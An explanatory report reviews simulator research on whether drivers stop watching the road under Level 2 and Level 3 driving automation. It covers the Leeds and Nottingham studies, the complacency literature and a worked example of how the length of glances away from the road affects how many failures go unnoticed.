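# Do drivers stop supervising self-driving cars? Evidence on complacency from driving simulators

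## What is a driver asked to do when the car drives itself?

Driving automation is hardware and software that performs part or all of the driving task continuously, unlike emergency braking, which acts only for a moment. Many new cars can stay in their lane and keep a distance from the car in front without the driver's help. In most of them, the driver must still either watch the road or be ready to take the wheel when the car signals. Since at least the 1990s, psychologists and engineers have studied how well people do this. Much of their evidence comes from driving simulators, where researchers can let the automation fail without hurting anyone.

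Most of this research uses terms from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes technical standards for the vehicle industry. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a typically skilled person could. Research on supervision mostly concerns Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and the system at all times. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car drives itself under set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals.

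A level applies to the feature in use, so one car may offer Level 2 on an open motorway and Level 3 in a traffic jam. The manufacturer assigns the level based on the role it intends the driver to have, so according to SAE International, no set of tests could conclusively establish it. Drivers cannot reliably feel the difference either, because Level 2 and Level 3 systems steer and brake in much the same way on a quiet road. They have to know from the manual or the display whether they may look away.

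### One motorway trip, told twice

Suppose a driver switches on partial (Level 2) automation on a motorway. The car now steers and holds its speed, while the driver watches the traffic, the lane markings and how the car responds to them. When a slow lorry appears ahead, the car brakes, and the driver checks that it is braking enough. Later, at some roadworks, the car follows the old lane markings towards a barrier. No alarm sounds, because a Level 2 system can recognise only some of the events on a road and it has missed this one. The driver has to notice the error and steer away. An automation error that comes with no warning is called a silent failure. Only a supervising driver can catch it, so nobody is watching for it if the driver is reading a message at that moment.

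On the same trip with conditional automation, the car steers, its sensors and software track the traffic, and the driver can read. The car brakes for the lorry, and the driver need not check. Before the roadworks, the system detects that it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for and issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control. It keeps driving while the driver puts the book down, looks up and takes the wheel. From then on, the driver steers, watches the road and must act if something goes wrong.

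How long the car goes on driving depends on the rules and the design. SAE International asks for "at least several seconds". *Safe performance of other activities in conditionally automated vehicles* (Kinnear, Stuttard and colleagues, 2020), a review for the British transport department, describes a more exact United Nations regulation adopted that year. The driver has at least ten seconds to respond. The car must escalate its warnings within four seconds of the first signal, for instance by vibrating the seat, and it stops in its lane if the driver still does nothing. The regulation also requires driver monitoring, in which sensors check every 30 seconds whether the driver is attentive or available, using at least two signs such as blinking or hand position. The 2020 rules capped the speed at 60 km/h, so the second trip could have happened only in slow traffic.

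Even under conditional automation, the driver should be ready to respond to some failures. If a tyre bursts, for example, the driver should react to the lurch of the car whether or not a takeover request follows. SAE International distinguishes this readiness from monitoring by comparing it to hearing a fire alarm, which a person can do without watching the alarm. Partial automation requires the driver to monitor as well.

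These are descriptions of a role, which a driver still has even when neglecting it. Someone who falls asleep under conditional automation is still the person who must take over, though legal duties are a separate matter. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, a paper on the driver's role, criticises the level taxonomies for never formally setting out what a driver can and cannot do. That criticism is only partly fair to the 2021 edition, which lists the driver's tasks at each level but doesn't list acceptable side tasks (things a driver does besides driving or supervising). Under that edition, drivers can also watch the road without looking at it constantly, so how much they can look away while still supervising remains a matter of judgement.

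### Handing over control and giving up supervision

Drivers of a partially automated car may hand over the steering and speed, but they must keep watching the road. In an early simulator experiment at the University of Leeds, Merat and Jamson (2009), *Is drivers' situation awareness influenced by a highly automated driving scenario?*, encouraged 39 drivers to turn on the automation during one stretch of road. All of them pressed the button as soon as the system became available, then took their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, as instructed. The researchers had also reminded them to oversee the driving at all times. The drivers' use of the automation does not by itself show whether any of them stopped supervising.

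Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, divide driving into steering, speed control and monitoring, and rate the driver's monitoring on a separate scale, alpha. An alpha of 1 means the driver is fully aware of what is going on, and 0 means the driver takes in nothing about the road, as when asleep. When the car controls both steering and speed, three states are possible, which differ only in alpha: the driver watches permanently (1), some of the time (between 0 and 1), or not at all (0). Two drivers using the same system in identical cars can therefore be in different states. Unlike SAE's levels, which describe what the driver should be doing, this scheme describes what the driver is doing. Researchers can't measure alpha directly, so they have to estimate it from where drivers look and how quickly they respond.

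Researchers use the word "handover" in opposite senses. Merat and Jamson, and Kinnear and colleagues, write of drivers handing over control to the car, while others use "handover" for the car giving control back. In this report, handing over control always means the driver giving control to the car, and takeover means the driver resuming it, whether asked to or not. The term "highly automated" can also mislead. In the Leeds experiments it describes a car whose driver must supervise, which is partial automation in SAE's terms.

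Takeovers also differ in what triggers them. A driver may take the wheel to overtake another car, in response to a takeover request, or because the car is heading for a barrier and no alarm has sounded. Takeover time is the interval from the request, or from the event that requires action, to the driver's first control input. Experimenters start and stop timing at different points, so takeover times from different studies may not be comparable.

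### Bainbridge's argument

Concern about how well people supervise automation predates self-driving cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers who think human operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave operators the tasks they can't automate, which are monitoring the system and taking over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that people are poorly suited to monitoring and that automation makes them worse at taking over.

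Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to Mackworth in 1950, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for this decline in people's ability to detect rare events the longer they watch. Bainbridge added that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long period. This is a separate problem from the vigilance decrement, which affects even people who are trying hard, because a system's good record gives people a reason to stop trying. That reason gets stronger as the automation improves.

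Bainbridge didn't see an easy remedy either. An alarm can detect rare faults, but someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Making the automation fail more often would keep operators alert, but they would trust it less.

Taking over is difficult because manual skills fade without use, and the operator needs them when something has already gone wrong and the task is harder than usual. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Plant operators who worked by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing, but a driver looking up from a phone has only seconds. For very fast failures that come without warning, Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would work.

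Bainbridge did not study drivers, and a motorway offers more to look at than a steady control panel. Merat and Jamson point out that watching the road is a more continuous task than a pilot's monitoring, so the half-hour limit is at best a rough guide to when a driver's attention will fail. The point about a good record applies more easily to cars, because it requires only a system that usually works. The resulting lapse is commonly called complacency, which means monitoring automation less than its actual reliability warrants, usually because it has worked well so far. Researchers disagree about whether drivers who look away should be called complacent.

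### How a simulator study works

The simplest driving simulators run on a desktop. A fixed-base simulator surrounds a car cabin with screens, but the cabin stays still. In a moving simulator, the cabin also shifts and tilts. The one at Leeds is a Jaguar inside a four-metre dome, with a 250-degree view ahead, on a platform that can also slide a further five metres along rails (Jamson, Merat and colleagues, 2013, *Behavioural changes in drivers experiencing highly-automated vehicle control in varying traffic conditions*). A driver in a moving simulator can feel the automation brake without looking up from a film. A fixed-base simulator lacks that cue, which may make the car's mistakes harder to notice than they would be on a road.

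Participants typically practise first, then drive similar stretches of virtual road with and without automation. The researchers compare each participant's results in the two conditions, and vary the order between participants so that practice and tiredness do not favour one condition.

Researchers record where drivers look with an eye tracker, usually a pair of small dashboard cameras with software that works out the direction of gaze. The eye rests on one thing (a fixation), then jumps to the next (a saccade). Percent road centre summarises the record as the percentage of gaze that falls on the centre of the road. In *Sensitivity of eye-movement measures to in-vehicle task difficulty*, Victor, Harbluk and Engström (2005) used data from 119 people, in real motorway traffic and in fixed-base simulators, and found this measure more sensitive and more reliable than older measures based on glances.

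Ahlstrom, Kircher and Kircher (2009), in *Considerations When Calculating Percent Road Centre from Eye Movement Data*, set out the calculation. The software finds the direction in which the driver looked most often during the drive and takes that as the road centre. Around it goes a circle with a radius of 8 degrees, which at a distance of 50 metres is about 14 metres across. Then:

percent road centre = 100 × (fixations inside the circle ÷ all fixations)

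A driver with 150 of 200 fixations inside the circle scores 75%. Earlier work put attentive drivers at around 70 to 80%, but Ahlstrom and colleagues recorded seven people in ordinary driving and found an average of 36%, with wide variation. A single score is therefore hard to interpret. A drop in the same driver's score between two conditions is better evidence.

Checking the door mirror is part of good supervision, but it lowers the score because the mirror is outside the circle. The circle is also centred on where the driver looks most often, so if someone watched a film for a whole automated drive, the "road centre" could in principle end up on the screen, unless the researchers set it from a manual drive. Gaze is also not the same as attention. *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* makes the general point that eye trackers objectively measure only gaze direction. A driver can stare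 at the road while thinking about something else, or notice a braking car in peripheral vision.

Many studies stage a dangerous event and time the driver's response. In *Engaging with Highly Automated Driving* (2015), for example, Louw, Merat and Jamson used a desktop simulator to put a stationary vehicle in the path of drivers who had been reading. In another study, Merat and Jamson limited the automated car's braking to 0.25 g, about 2.5 metres per second squared, and made the car in front brake at 6 metres per second squared, so the automated car could not stop in time by itself. In each event, a visible cause, such as an oncoming car starting to turn across the road, appeared about three seconds before the car in front braked, so an attentive driver could anticipate the braking.

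Participants driving manually braked an average of 0.4 seconds after the brake lights of the car in front came on, compared with 1.9 seconds when using automation. Inattention may not explain all of the difference. The researchers had told participants to keep their feet off the pedals during automated driving, and that an alarm would sound if the automation could not cope. Some may have waited for the alarm. Even at the traffic lights, the easiest event to anticipate, 20 of the 39 braked only after it sounded.

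Nobody could ethically stage such near-collisions on a public road, or put 39 people through the same one. But participants in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, and Kinnear and colleagues give this as a caveat to the high trust in automation that simulator studies tend to find.

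## Do people in simulators give up supervision when they are free to?

Many people in simulators at least partly stop supervising when they are free to. In experiments where researchers supplied films or let people bring their phones, drivers spent much of the time looking away from the road once the car was steering and controlling its speed. Whether they were neglecting a duty depends on their instructions, which differed between studies.

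### Films and magazines in the Leeds simulator

In 2013, Jamson and colleagues reported an experiment with 49 people in the moving simulator at Leeds. All drove more than 6,000 miles a year, and their average age was about 37. Each person drove a three-lane British motorway twice, for about 45 minutes each time. One drive was manual, and in the other the driver could press a button to have the car keep to its lane, hold 70 mph and stay 1.5 seconds behind any vehicle in front. Both drives included stretches of light traffic (500 vehicles per lane per hour) and heavy traffic (1,500). The researchers varied the order between people.

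Before setting off, the drivers chose from sweets, magazines and hand-held games, and picked films or television programmes to play on a screen in the middle of the dashboard. They could also use the radio. They had the same options on the manual drive. A researcher in the control room watched each driver and logged how long each activity lasted.

| Measure | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Percent road centre | 74.5% | 54.0% |
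| Time with a film or programme playing | 2.6% | 32.5% |
| Time with the radio on | 41.1% | 54.1% |
| Time in the middle lane | 49.5% | 71.5% |
| Time in the overtaking lane | 32.3% | 13.3% |
| Time with eyes closed, a sign of drowsiness | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| Time less than 20 seconds from hitting the vehicle ahead, at current speeds | 8.3% | 5.8% |

The drivers supervised less with automation, but on average they did not stop, since more than half of their fixations were still on the road ahead. Their attention to the road may have fallen somewhat more than measured, because for the drivers who watched films the most, the screen could have been counted as the "road centre".

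Traffic did not affect where people looked when they drove manually. With automation, they looked at the road more in heavy traffic and showed fewer signs of drowsiness. This is the most reassuring result in the paper, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the overall fall in attention. If traffic had no such effect on where drivers using automation looked, a pattern this strong would still appear by chance about 4% of the time, just under the usual 5% limit. The equivalent figure for the overall fall is below 0.001%.

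The lane results don't show that drivers stopped supervising. To overtake, a driver had to switch the automation off, change lanes, pass the slower vehicle, move back and switch the automation on again. Most of the time, people stayed in the middle lane and accepted a longer journey. They were reluctant to take back control, but they could still have been watching the road closely while they followed slower vehicles.

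In their abstract, Jamson and colleagues cautiously concluded that the greater use of entertainment "might suggest that drivers appear happy to forgo their supervisory responsibilities" in favor of "a more entertaining highly-automated drive". They also inferred that drivers take those responsibilities more seriously in heavy traffic. Later in the paper, they wrote more firmly that participants were clearly willing to compromise their monitoring.

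The instructions make even the cautious version hard to interpret, because someone who watches a film that the experimenter has just offered is not clearly giving up a responsibility. The researchers asked drivers to hand control to the car "as soon as you are comfortable" and to imagine a leisurely trip with no great time pressure. They also told drivers that they were free to do any of the activities when it felt appropriate. The paper's account of the briefing includes no instruction to keep watching the road. The researchers had a good reason to be this permissive, since they wanted to find out whether entertainment could relieve the monotony of monitoring without making the drive less safe.

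Nothing dangerous happened on the drives either. The gap to the car in front sometimes shrank well below 1.5 seconds, but the researchers controlled the simulated traffic so that the automation could always avoid a collision, even when the driver was looking away. Jamson and colleagues thought the smooth automation and lack of danger had probably raised people's confidence, and they left open whether people would watch a film so readily on a real road.

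### Automating the steering or the speed

An earlier experiment in the same simulator, *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving* (Carsten, Lai and colleagues, 2012), tested automated speed control and steering separately and then together. In it, 49 people drove the same 55 miles of motorway three times. The first drive was manual. On the second, the car controlled only its speed for 25 of the drivers and only its steering for the other 24. On the third, it controlled both for everyone. The drivers could eat, read, do puzzles, watch a DVD, put on make-up or play an air guitar game. The researchers told them that the automation was 100% reliable, but asked them to be as careful as they would in the real world.

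On the second drive, drivers who still had to steer while the car controlled their speed had a film playing for 4.0% of the journey, slightly more than the 3.5% of their manual drive. Among drivers who controlled their speed while the car steered, film time rose from 1.6% to 18.0%. Instances of eating rose from 3 to 22 in this group, and from 9 to 17 in the group that still had to steer. Once the car did both jobs, film time rose to 43.7% among drivers whose car had previously only steered, and to 23.1% among those whose car had only controlled speed.

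Carsten and colleagues attributed the difference to how far ahead a driver has to look for each task. Drivers who are steering have to watch the road in front of them, because a small error in direction can take the car out of its lane within a few seconds. Controlling speed on an open motorway mostly means correcting small deviations, so a driver whose car steers itself only needs to check occasionally for a vehicle ahead.

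The explanation is plausible, but the experiment exaggerated the contrast. Drivers usually had no vehicle ahead to check for, because one appeared only if a driver controlling the speed chose to break the limit. In dense traffic, speed control would have demanded more attention. The difference in film time between the groups was also not statistically significant. A gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time on the second drive and 8% on the third.

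Drivers varied widely around these averages. Twenty-four of the 49 never switched the DVD on during any of the three drives, so the other 25 must have had something playing for about 65% of the final drive on average. The drivers who never used the DVD also watched the road less as the car took over more of the driving, glancing less often at the central region, so the films account for only part of the change.

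Everyone drove in the same order, from manual driving to automation of both jobs. The researchers chose this order to see whether experience with one kind of help carried over to the next drive, but it meant that automation increased together with time on the road. By the third drive, people had spent about 90 minutes on an identical motorway, and they may have turned to a film because they were bored or had grown used to the simulator. The eye-closure data showed no steady rise in drowsiness from drive to drive, which is evidence against fatigue but doesn't rule out boredom. Heart rate fell across the drives, which the researchers took as a sign of lower effort, but this too could be due to automation, time in the simulator, or both.

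Two comparisons suggest that the order of the drives does not explain everything. The speed group's film time barely changed between the first and second drives, so repeating the road did not by itself make people spend more time on the film, at least while they had to steer. Jamson and colleagues, who did vary the order, found a film time of 32.5% when the car both steered and controlled its speed, close to the average of about 33% across the two groups here.

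### A week of commuting in Nottingham

The Leeds drivers had about 45 minutes with a car that did both jobs. *How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future?* (Burnett, Large and Salanitri, 2019) is a study for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity. In it, 49 people drove a 30-minute commute in a fixed-base simulator at the same time of day on five consecutive days. The car could drive itself for about 20 minutes of each commute, on a dual carriageway. The participants had an average age of 32, and most were staff or postgraduates at the University of Nottingham.

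The study simulated conditional automation. An information sheet explained that the car could control "all aspects of the driving task", but that drivers might have to take over "given appropriate notice". The researchers asked people to imagine what they would do in such a car and to bring whatever they needed, with no limits on what they brought. Drivers could hand over control with a spoken command but never had to. On average they gave the command about eight seconds after the automation became available, though a few waited about a minute.

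On the first day, drivers gave almost 70% of their visual attention to side tasks, and by the fifth day over 80%. More than 80% of them used a smartphone, and up to a quarter read books or papers. Some propped a laptop against the steering wheel or held a book so that it hid the road completely. Video from the first, third and fifth days showed one driver asleep on the third day and two on the fifth. Privacy concerns ruled out eye trackers, so the researchers judged from the video where people were looking. The attention percentages are therefore not directly comparable with the percent road centre scores from Leeds.

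On the fourth day, drivers met thick fog during the automated stretch. An urgent alarm gave them ten seconds to take over instead of the usual sixty, and they drove by hand for eight to ten minutes until the fog cleared. Their trust ratings did not fall that day or the next. Average trust was 5.4 out of 7 on the first day and generally rose over the week. Acceptance of the technology seemed to dip after the emergency, though not by a statistically significant amount, and was highest on the final day. From a driver's point of view, the system had arguably worked, since it detected the fog and gave a warning.

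#### How they used the notice

On ordinary days, the car announced "prepare to drive" 60 seconds before the end of the automated stretch and told drivers to take control when 10 seconds remained. Many did not use the minute to prepare. After the announcement, 31 of the 49 drivers kept glancing at their side task on the first day, and 29 did on the fifth. The number who kept using a device or spent time packing it away rose from 14 to 17. Drivers took an average of 16 seconds to put both hands on the wheel on the first day and 20 seconds on the fifth. On the last day, four drivers took more than a minute, by which time the notice had run out.

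Burnett and colleagues interpreted this as growing complacency and confidence. But other measures improved. Drivers took four seconds to first look up at the road on the fifth day, compared with seven on the first. The number with their eyes on the road when they resumed control rose from 22 to 39, and the number visibly startled by the takeover fell from 26 to 6. By the fifth day, many drivers seem to have learned how much of the minute's warning they needed and spent the rest on their phones. That works as long as every takeover happens where drivers expect it and with a minute's warning.

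#### How they drove afterwards

Drivers controlled the car poorly in their first seconds of manual driving. On Monday, the cars drifted left by more than 2 metres on average within three seconds, crossing into the next lane. Ten seconds after the takeover, they were still about 1.5 metres from the centre of their own lane. On Tuesday and Wednesday, drivers needed about eight seconds to get back within their lane. On Thursday and Friday, they stayed inside it, though 0.5 to 0.8 metres off centre. Most drivers also sped up for about five seconds before settling back to around 70 mph.

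The researchers thought drivers probably wobbled because they needed time to get used to the wheel and pedals again. If so, even a driver who had watched the road throughout might have wobbled. Some drivers might instead have wanted to move out of the outside lane, where the automated car had been travelling, but the researchers doubted this because people eventually steered back towards the centre of that lane. The steady improvement over the week suggests that part of the problem was unfamiliarity with the simulator or with its takeovers.

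Drivers kept to their lane best on Thursday, after the emergency. Burnett and colleagues suspected that the alarm had made the drivers concentrate harder. Even so, the drivers' lane position varied by about 13 centimetres more, and their speed by 1.9 mph more, than earlier that day before they switched on the automation. Fog can make people drive less steadily in any car, so the automation did not necessarily cause the difference.

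The researchers also tested two changes to the display. Half of the drivers received a prompt to check for hazards before taking control, while the others were only told to take control. In the emergency, 36% of drivers with the prompt checked both side mirrors. Without it, nobody checked the right mirror and under 4% checked the left. Separately, about half of the drivers could see how well the car's sensors were working. These drivers had put a hand on the wheel and looked at the road 2.1 seconds sooner than the rest. Neither change measurably affected how steadily people drove after the emergency.

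Large, Burnett and colleagues re-analysed the lane data from the same experiment in a conference paper, *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*. They used a method better suited to the data's uneven distribution and still found an improvement over the week. They also pointed out that a study that ended on the first day could have reached different conclusions from one that measured only the fifth. Measuring attention on a single visit would have understated how much people looked away.

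### What each study permitted

Drivers must watch the road under partial automation but not under conditional automation, so the three sets of results do not measure the same thing.

| Study | Driver's role when the car did both jobs | What the researchers told drivers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamson and colleagues | Watch the road throughout (partial automation) | Hand over control when comfortable; take up side tasks when it feels appropriate | Percent road centre of 54.0%, against 74.5% in manual driving |
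| Carsten and colleagues | Watch the road throughout (partial automation) | The system is 100% reliable; take due care as in the real world | Film playing for 23.1% of the drive (speed group) and 43.7% (steering group) |
| Burnett and colleagues | Be ready to take over on request (conditional automation) | The car can do all of the driving; you may have to take over with notice | Side tasks took almost 70% of visual attention on day one and over 80% on day five |

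Most of what the Nottingham drivers did was within their role. The 80% figure reflects how people fill time when the car does not need them to watch. It is not evidence that they abandoned supervision, because nobody had asked them to supervise. Only a few fell short of what conditional automation requires. A sleeping driver may not respond to a takeover request, and a driver who has covered the display with papers can hear the request but not see it.

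The car at Leeds was designed to need constant supervision, so anyone absorbed in a film was neglecting the role. But the drivers were in a laboratory, where the researchers had given them a DVD player and permission to use it. Their behaviour shows that people will look away from the road when a car drives smoothly and someone in charge has said that they may, but not that they would disobey a clear instruction to watch. Carsten and colleagues came closer to such an instruction when they asked for due care, but they also said that the system would not fail, which gave drivers who believed them little reason to supervise.

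### Drivers who would rather keep control

People in other research were much less willing to let a car drive. Linehan, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Handing Over the Keys*, interviewed 12 drivers in Cork, Ireland, after two 12-minute drives in a simulator built around a Volkswagen Polo. The car behaved normally on one drive, but on the other it took control nine times, at hazards such as a pedestrian crossing the road or a vehicle reversing out of a driveway. Each time, the steering wheel and pedals had no effect for 5 to 30 seconds.

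Most of the drivers disliked the car taking over. They said they would "hate" giving up control or that it would be "scary", and several could not tell why the car had stepped in. Some began to doubt their own driving because they took each intervention as a sign that they had missed something. One driver paid closer attention to keep the car from taking over. But another was relieved when the car stopped for a pedestrian, and most accepted the idea of losing control when they had reacted too slowly. Many enjoyed driving and saw little point in a car that made them passengers.

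The car in this study took control without giving drivers a choice, and only when something was going wrong. The researchers had also told drivers that whether the system stepped in would depend on how well they drove, so each intervention could feel like a criticism. The interviews are good evidence that people resent being overridden, but much weaker evidence about whether the same people would switch on automation on a quiet motorway and pick up a magazine.

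*Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) describes an experiment in Liège, Belgium, in which 29 people drove the same route six times, through a small town and along a motorway. They were free to turn adaptive cruise control on and off. This system controls only the car's speed, holding a set speed and slowing down for the vehicle in front. On half of the drives, they also had to add pairs of two-digit numbers aloud.

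The drivers used the system about 52% of the time the car was moving when traffic was light, and about 42% when traffic was heavy and there were roadworks. Neither heavier traffic without roadworks nor the mental arithmetic made a significant difference. People switched the system on three or four times a drive in every condition, but they left it on for less time when the road was more complicated.

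This fits the Leeds finding that drivers pay more attention when the traffic is heavy. But the simulator's design may also have discouraged drivers from using cruise control near roadworks. While it was on, the brake pedal did nothing, and drivers had to press a button on the steering wheel before they could brake. This would not apply in an ordinary car. Since the drivers always had to steer, the experiment shows when people hand over one part of the driving, not whether they stop watching the road.

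### Why people distrust these cars but still look away

Surveys usually find that most people are reluctant to use self-driving cars. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) found that 57% of adults surveyed in 29 countries in 2024 were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. People in Japan and South Korea were more at ease with the idea, but country explained only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes to the uses of AI in the survey. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Yet in Britain, the Nottingham drivers handed over control within about eight seconds, and the Leeds drivers watched films.

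Part of the gap arises because the surveys asked about driverless cars, in which a person is a passenger. In the simulators, people sat behind a steering wheel, had handed over control themselves, and could take it back whenever they wanted. Someone can reasonably refuse to be a passenger in a driverless car but accept automation they can override. Unease about driverless cars also isn't only about safety. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reported that British people feared job losses most, and that worry gives nobody a reason to watch the road more closely.

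Surveys of the public also include people who would never volunteer to try an automated car, while the simulator studies relied on volunteers. The Leeds experiments took only people who drove a lot. In Liège, 22 of the 29 drivers said before the experiment that they favoured semi-autonomous or autonomous vehicles, some because they could do other things on the way. A group like that would probably hand over control sooner than the average driver.

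Researchers also prompted some of the willingness seen in simulators. In the 2012 Leeds experiment, drivers who forgot to switch the automation on were reminded over the intercom, so their use of it isn't evidence that they wanted to use it. Jamson and colleagues acknowledged that people may have switched the system on only because they were asked to. The Nottingham study is better evidence of willingness, because drivers could have driven the whole way by hand. But nobody could be hurt in that study either, which makes it easier to pick up a phone.

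Experience may also narrow the gap. Most people who answer surveys about driverless cars have probably never ridden in one, and many of the drivers Linehan and colleagues interviewed said they could not trust such a system until they had used it in their own car. The Nottingham drivers' first trust rating, given after half an hour with the system, was already well above the middle of the scale. In YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, most people said they were uncomfortable, but they also tended to believe that such cars would one day be as safe as those with human drivers.

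These explanations are hard to separate because the surveys and the simulator studies involved different people and different kinds of car. Researchers could test them directly by asking a cross-section of drivers how willing they are to hand over control and look away, then recording what the same drivers do in an automated car.

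## Is looking away complacency or a reasonable use of attention?

Researchers often call drivers complacent when they look away while the car drives. The word implies that the drivers should have been watching more, which is hard to establish. Pilots and accident investigators used the term long before driving researchers did. People in aviation were already arguing about it in 1981, when Wiener gave a talk called "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?". *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes a passage from the talk that attributes complacency to experience, training and knowledge, all of which are supposed to make flying safer. The article also notes that a well-known scheme for classifying human error in accidents lists complacency without defining it.

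### Complacency in the laboratory

The experiments in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) made complacency measurable using a flight simulation on a personal computer. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch. Its detection rate stayed high or low throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

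After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at catching the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Parasuraman and colleagues described this as the first empirical evidence that complacency caused by automation harms performance. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference.

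The main comparison was between steady and changing automation, so it does not show whether people watch less as automation gets better. Other experiments suggest that they do. May and colleagues, also in 1993, found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they monitored without automation. In later laboratory work, people monitored less well as they gained experience with a system, and more reliable systems led to more trust and poorer monitoring.

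The result for monitoring alone fits an earlier simulation of air traffic control. Researchers did not find that people became less alert or worse at spotting conflicts between aircraft when a fallible computer aid helped them look, although they had expected both.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices. On this account, people attend to the tasks that will go wrong without them and give the automated task whatever attention is left.

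People in the flight simulation had a good reason to neglect the automated task, because the researchers had given them two others to do. Drivers in the Leeds simulator had no other job once the car was steering and controlling its speed. A film may compete for attention much as a fuel gauge does, but the driver chose to put it on. Competition for attention can therefore explain how drivers come to look away, but it doesn't establish whether looking away is reasonable.

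It also suggests that drivers with nothing else to do will keep watching the road, and a recent experiment partly supports this. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tested 34 people in a Peugeot 308 facing a 180-degree screen. The car simulated conditional automation on country roads and a motorway, through roadworks and a traffic jam, and signalled the driver to take over several times. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and had no side task, and the researchers expected them to stay focused on the drive.

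In Cai and colleagues' study, the time people spent looking at the outside scene did not differ significantly between automated and manual driving. With automation, they looked about 1.6 times as long at a tablet on the dashboard and at the central mirror, and about a third as long at the speedometer. Looking at the tablet was arguably part of supervising, since it showed the speed limit, any roadworks ahead and how well the car could sense its surroundings. But the outside scene included the landscape on both sides, so a driver gazing at a field scored the same as one watching the car in front.

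### How often would an ideal monitor look?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to inferring complacency from missed failures. Someone watching several things will sometimes be looking at the wrong one when another fails, however sensibly they divide their attention. To show complacency, a researcher must first work out how often an ideal monitor would look, then show that the person looked less often. In a passage quoted by Aerossurance, Moray and Inagaki added that calling operators complacent blames them for behaviour that "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

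How much a driver should watch depends on what the driver is trying to achieve. A driver who wants to catch every failure has to look often enough to notice each one before it becomes dangerous. If that leaves three seconds, the driver can never look away for longer than three seconds, whether the car fails every day or once in ten years. But a driver who weighs the harm of a missed failure against the value of doing something else can reasonably watch less when failures are rarer.

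*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to calculate the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The researchers assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and looked for the lowest. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation were monitoring less efficiently, which looks like complacency, but they became more efficient over time. If a good record had been making them complacent, they should have become less efficient as the record grew longer. They may instead have been learning how to divide their attention.

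We can try the same test on the Leeds finding that drivers using automation looked at the road more in heavy traffic. An ideal monitor would probably do this too, because more can go wrong in heavy traffic and there is less time to respond. The finding is therefore some evidence against indifference, although heavy traffic also puts more moving objects in front of drivers, and these may attract the eye without any judgement about risk. Nobody calculated how much an ideal monitor would have looked at the road in light or heavy traffic, so we can't tell from this result whether the drivers watched enough in either.

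The 2013 Leeds experiment also raises a problem for the usual definition of complacency, which depends on the automation's actual reliability. By that definition, none of the drivers was complacent, because the car could always avoid a collision by itself, but the drivers did not know this. It seems fairer to judge them by what they had reason to believe, and less than an hour of smooth driving gave them little reason to believe that the car would never fail.

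### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a driver using partial automation alternates between looking away for 10 seconds and watching the road for 10 seconds throughout the trip. Occasionally the automation fails without alerting the driver, who must notice within 3 seconds to prevent a crash.

If the failure starts while the driver is watching, the driver sees it. If it starts in the last 3 seconds of looking away, the driver looks up in time. The driver misses it only if it starts with more than 3 seconds of the away period left, which is true for 7 seconds in every 20, or 35% of the time. In general, when the time away is longer than the time available:

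share of failures missed = (seconds away − seconds available) ÷ (seconds away + seconds watching)

The length of each look away strongly affects how many failures a driver misses. The three drivers below all watch the road for half of the trip, but one misses no failures and another misses nearly half of them.

| Seconds away | Seconds watching | Share of time watching | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
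| 3 | 3 | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 35% |
| 30 | 30 | 50% | 45% |

An average such as percent road centre therefore cannot show on its own whether someone is supervising well enough.

Now suppose the automation fails once every 1,000 hours. The driver who looks away for 10 seconds at a time misses one failure in about 2,860 hours. Someone who drives for an hour a day would take almost eight years to drive that long, and would spend about 1,430 of those hours looking away. A million such drivers would drive a million hours a day, so the automation would fail about 1,000 times a day, and they would miss about 350 of those failures.

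Most drivers look away day after day and nothing bad happens, so their own experience reassures them. In the first year, about 69% of drivers will meet no failure, and about 88% will miss none. Only someone with records from the whole fleet, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, can see the 350 missed failures a day. If the automation became ten times as reliable, drivers across the fleet would still miss 35 failures a day, but each driver would miss only one about every 78 years on average and would have even less reason to suspect a problem.

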